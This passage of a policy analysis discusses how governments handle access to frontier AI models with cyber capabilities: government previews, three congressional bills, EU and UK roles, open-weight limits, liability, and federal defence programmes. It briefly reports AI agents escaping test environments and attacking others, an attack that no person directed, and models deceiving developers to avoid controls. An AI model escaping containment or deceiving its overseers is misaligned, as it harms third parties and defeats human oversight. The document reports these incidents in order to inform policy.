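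### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI acted on the lesson within two weeks. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part, while RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July.

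The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a preview is voluntary in name only when the government has just punished a company that went ahead without its approval. The centre is a left-leaning advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump, but the free-market James Madison Institute also warns that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. They are right that companies are under pressure to comply. Although OpenAI had a legal right to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, no sensible board would have relied on that right.

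Louise Marie Hurel makes a broader objection in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. She argues that governments are moving decisions about who may use a model out of ordinary politics and into national security, where a few people decide without others being able to see why. She calls this securitisation. She accepts that the most capable models deserve security attention, but objects to secret criteria and the lack of any way to contest a decision.

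Hurel expects three bad effects. Each company and government will invent its own tiers, countries outside the United States will be shut out, and companies that negotiate alone will give in to government demands. Events in June fit the last two fairly well. She also worries that officials will concentrate on the newest closed models and neglect basic security. The recent attacks on old weaknesses support that concern.

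Her remedy is a common standard with published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner. RUSI has drafted a matrix that matches levels of access to levels of risk, mainly for outside evaluators. For government previews, Hurel would apply old rules of information security, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. She asks whether 30 days is the minimum time a review needs or merely what the parties could agree on.

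A common vetting standard would help penetration testers, who now have to apply to each company separately. But a single vetting mistake could then shut an honest researcher out of every company's models, or give an impostor access to all of them. Companies could limit both problems by sharing the criteria but making their own decisions about each applicant.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun work on a narrower standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The technique that led to the June directive would have scored very low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same, though it may have scored high on ease of use. If the government had agreed to such a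 scale beforehand, withdrawing a product worldwide would have been harder to justify.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals to regulate the most capable models were before Congress in early December, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

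Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalizing what the administration already does. A formal process would be better for defenders than the current practice if it came with deadlines and published reasons. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that a law would bind both this president and the next, whereas the next president can undo an executive measure as easily as this one made it.

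Any licensing law also has to define what counts as a release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, offered to different people. If giving Mythos 5 to a few dozen approved defenders counts as a release, they have to wait for the regulator's approval. If it doesn't, a company can give its most dangerous version to anyone it chooses without approval. A sensible law would let vetted defenders start early under security conditions and require the full review only for public release.

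The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Six House members from both parties introduced it in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The revised bill drops the July version's ban on new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, noted that the July bill gave a new under secretary 180 days to write all the required rules but created the office in a single line among the definitions. A regulator without enough skilled staff would either delay defenders' access or approve whatever companies sent it.

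The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, with one Republican among its backers. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay about five months behind closed ones, by then they will have matched every closed model released in the first 13 months.

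In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If Hashim's reading is correct, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

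California and New York already have frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft called the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Unlike the state laws, the federal draft would count some safety incidents that harm nobody, but it would leave out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid controls. After the July break-ins, a good reporting law should cover both kinds of incident.

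### Who decides for a hospital abroad

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants to use a restricted American AI model to check its systems for security flaws. The company that makes the model decides first whether to grant access. It may not operate its access programme in France, or it may prefer larger organisations.

The US government then has an informal say and possibly a veto. Under the executive order, officials can help choose the trusted partners for a new model. Nobody outside the framework knows whether those partners can include foreign governments, let alone foreign hospitals. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. The Commerce Department could also send another letter, which would end the hospital's access to the model that evening.

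France has the least say. The EU's AI Act gives the EU powers over general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wants them. As The Next Web reported in August, the European Commission can now also restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can use these powers to keep an unsafe model out of Europe, but not to gain access to a model that the US government or the model's maker withholds.

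Hurel considers the EU's published legal basis its main difference from the US, where the threshold is classified. But the European system also has gaps. Its code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term, and developers hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

Britain's AISI usually gets along with developers more easily, since it tests models without regulating them. The American order may weaken its position, because if AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it could receive a new model up to 30 days after the US government. The delay would matter to British hospitals and banks, which rely on AISI's findings for early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

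Since 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services with the government. The James Madison Institute describes the system as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. A licensing system can limit cyber misuse only if the regulator tests whether models will assist with it.

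Allies who can't count on American models have reason to build or adopt others. Hurel cites a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to design a national frontier model, and a programme in Singapore that builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A national model is slow and expensive to develop and may still be weaker than the one it replaces. Open-weight Chinese models are available immediately, so restricting allied defenders' access to American models could mainly win customers for Chinese developers.

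The United States could avoid much of this by letting allied governments nominate hospitals, banks and utilities for access, under the same security conditions as American ones. It could also promise notice before cutting anyone off, except in an emergency. Companies can make commitments too. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise would not have kept Mythos 5 running on 12 June, but it makes it harder for a company to comply quietly with an order.

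### Limits on open weights

None of these controls works on a model once its developer has published the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but the rule excluded weights that anyone could already download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. US export rules also exempt software that is widely available, so they are poorly suited to controlling open models.

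A new law could bar American developers from publishing very capable models, or bar American companies from hosting foreign ones. The government could enforce it almost only against companies with offices in the country. Criminals would keep the copies they have and download new ones from abroad. Hugging Face's responders, who needed a Chinese open-weight model to read their own attack logs, would have had to break the law or work without the model.

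As long as the strongest open models come from China, an American ban would therefore hurt American defenders more than attackers. A ban would make more sense if American developers were about to publish something stronger than any foreign open model. According to Axios' sources, officials discussed open models with industry when they presented the framework in August, but what they decided is not public.

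### Security duties and liability

Governments can also hold AI companies responsible for their models' behavior and security. California is trying this under existing law. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation. OpenAI's own timeline, which includes warnings in May and June, will probably be important evidence.

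Criminal law is less suited to such cases. The executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutions may deter some criminals, but no person directed the July attack.

The EU may test its AI Act on the same events. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and attacked others. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law has a serious gap, because the model that did most of the damage in July was never on sale.

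Making AI companies liable whenever a customer misuses a model would lead them to block even more security work than they do now. The SAFE AI Act draft is better targeted because it covers harm that a model does to others without anyone intending it. Companies would then have a reason to improve their isolation and monitoring, but little reason to refuse penetration testers.

A duty to protect model weights would need a measurable standard, and RAND's five security levels are the obvious candidate. Legislators could require a higher level for more dangerous models. They would also need rules for source code and lists of unfixed flaws, which the levels don't cover. Neither duties nor lawsuits would do much about a developer in a country that ignores them.

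### A federal plan to help defenders

Governments can help defenders without restricting anyone's access to a model. The executive order directs officials to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to cyber tools and, where appropriate, covered models. It also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

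The clearinghouse could prevent some of the duplicated work that burdens open-source maintainers. It would also hold many unfixed software flaws, and the NSA, which helps run it, breaks into foreign computers as part of its job. Software makers may want a firm promise that the agency won't use their reports for spying. Anthropic has agreed to take part in the clearinghouse. The White House has separately launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, according to The Next Web.

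Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a fuller plan. They argue that programmes such as Glasswing give defenders a model but too little help using it. The order overlaps with parts of their proposal.

Its first part is a federal strategy for differential access. The National Cyber Director's office and the National Security Council would lead a task force to decide which agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators most need cyber-capable models. The government would then negotiate access with AI companies to current and future models, including cheap ones as well as the best. In return, it could help the companies protect their model weights. Long-term agreements would give a utility more certainty than access that a company can withdraw, but they would also give officials another way to pressure the companies.

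The second part covers software the government wrote for its own use. Glasswing's partners check commercial and open-source programs, but nobody outside the government is responsible for checking the government's own software. Agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in old code and check new code before using it. This is a sensible place to start, because the government can give itself access, set its own deadlines and install its own patches.

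Under the third part, the government would pay for tools and standards that automate defence. The NSA and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, would try out AI penetration testers on federal networks, then perhaps offer them to states and infrastructure operators. National laboratories, AI companies and operators would build systems that recommend what to do when a patch can't be installed. This advice could help the hospital in the earlier example more than early access to Mythos would.

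The proposal offers little to defenders outside the United States. It also needs funding, and the executive order provides no new money. The order gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grants could support people developing AI tools that detect flaws, and the rest of the order depends on funds that Congress makes available. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for defenders of essential services, which is a larger public commitment than any in the order.
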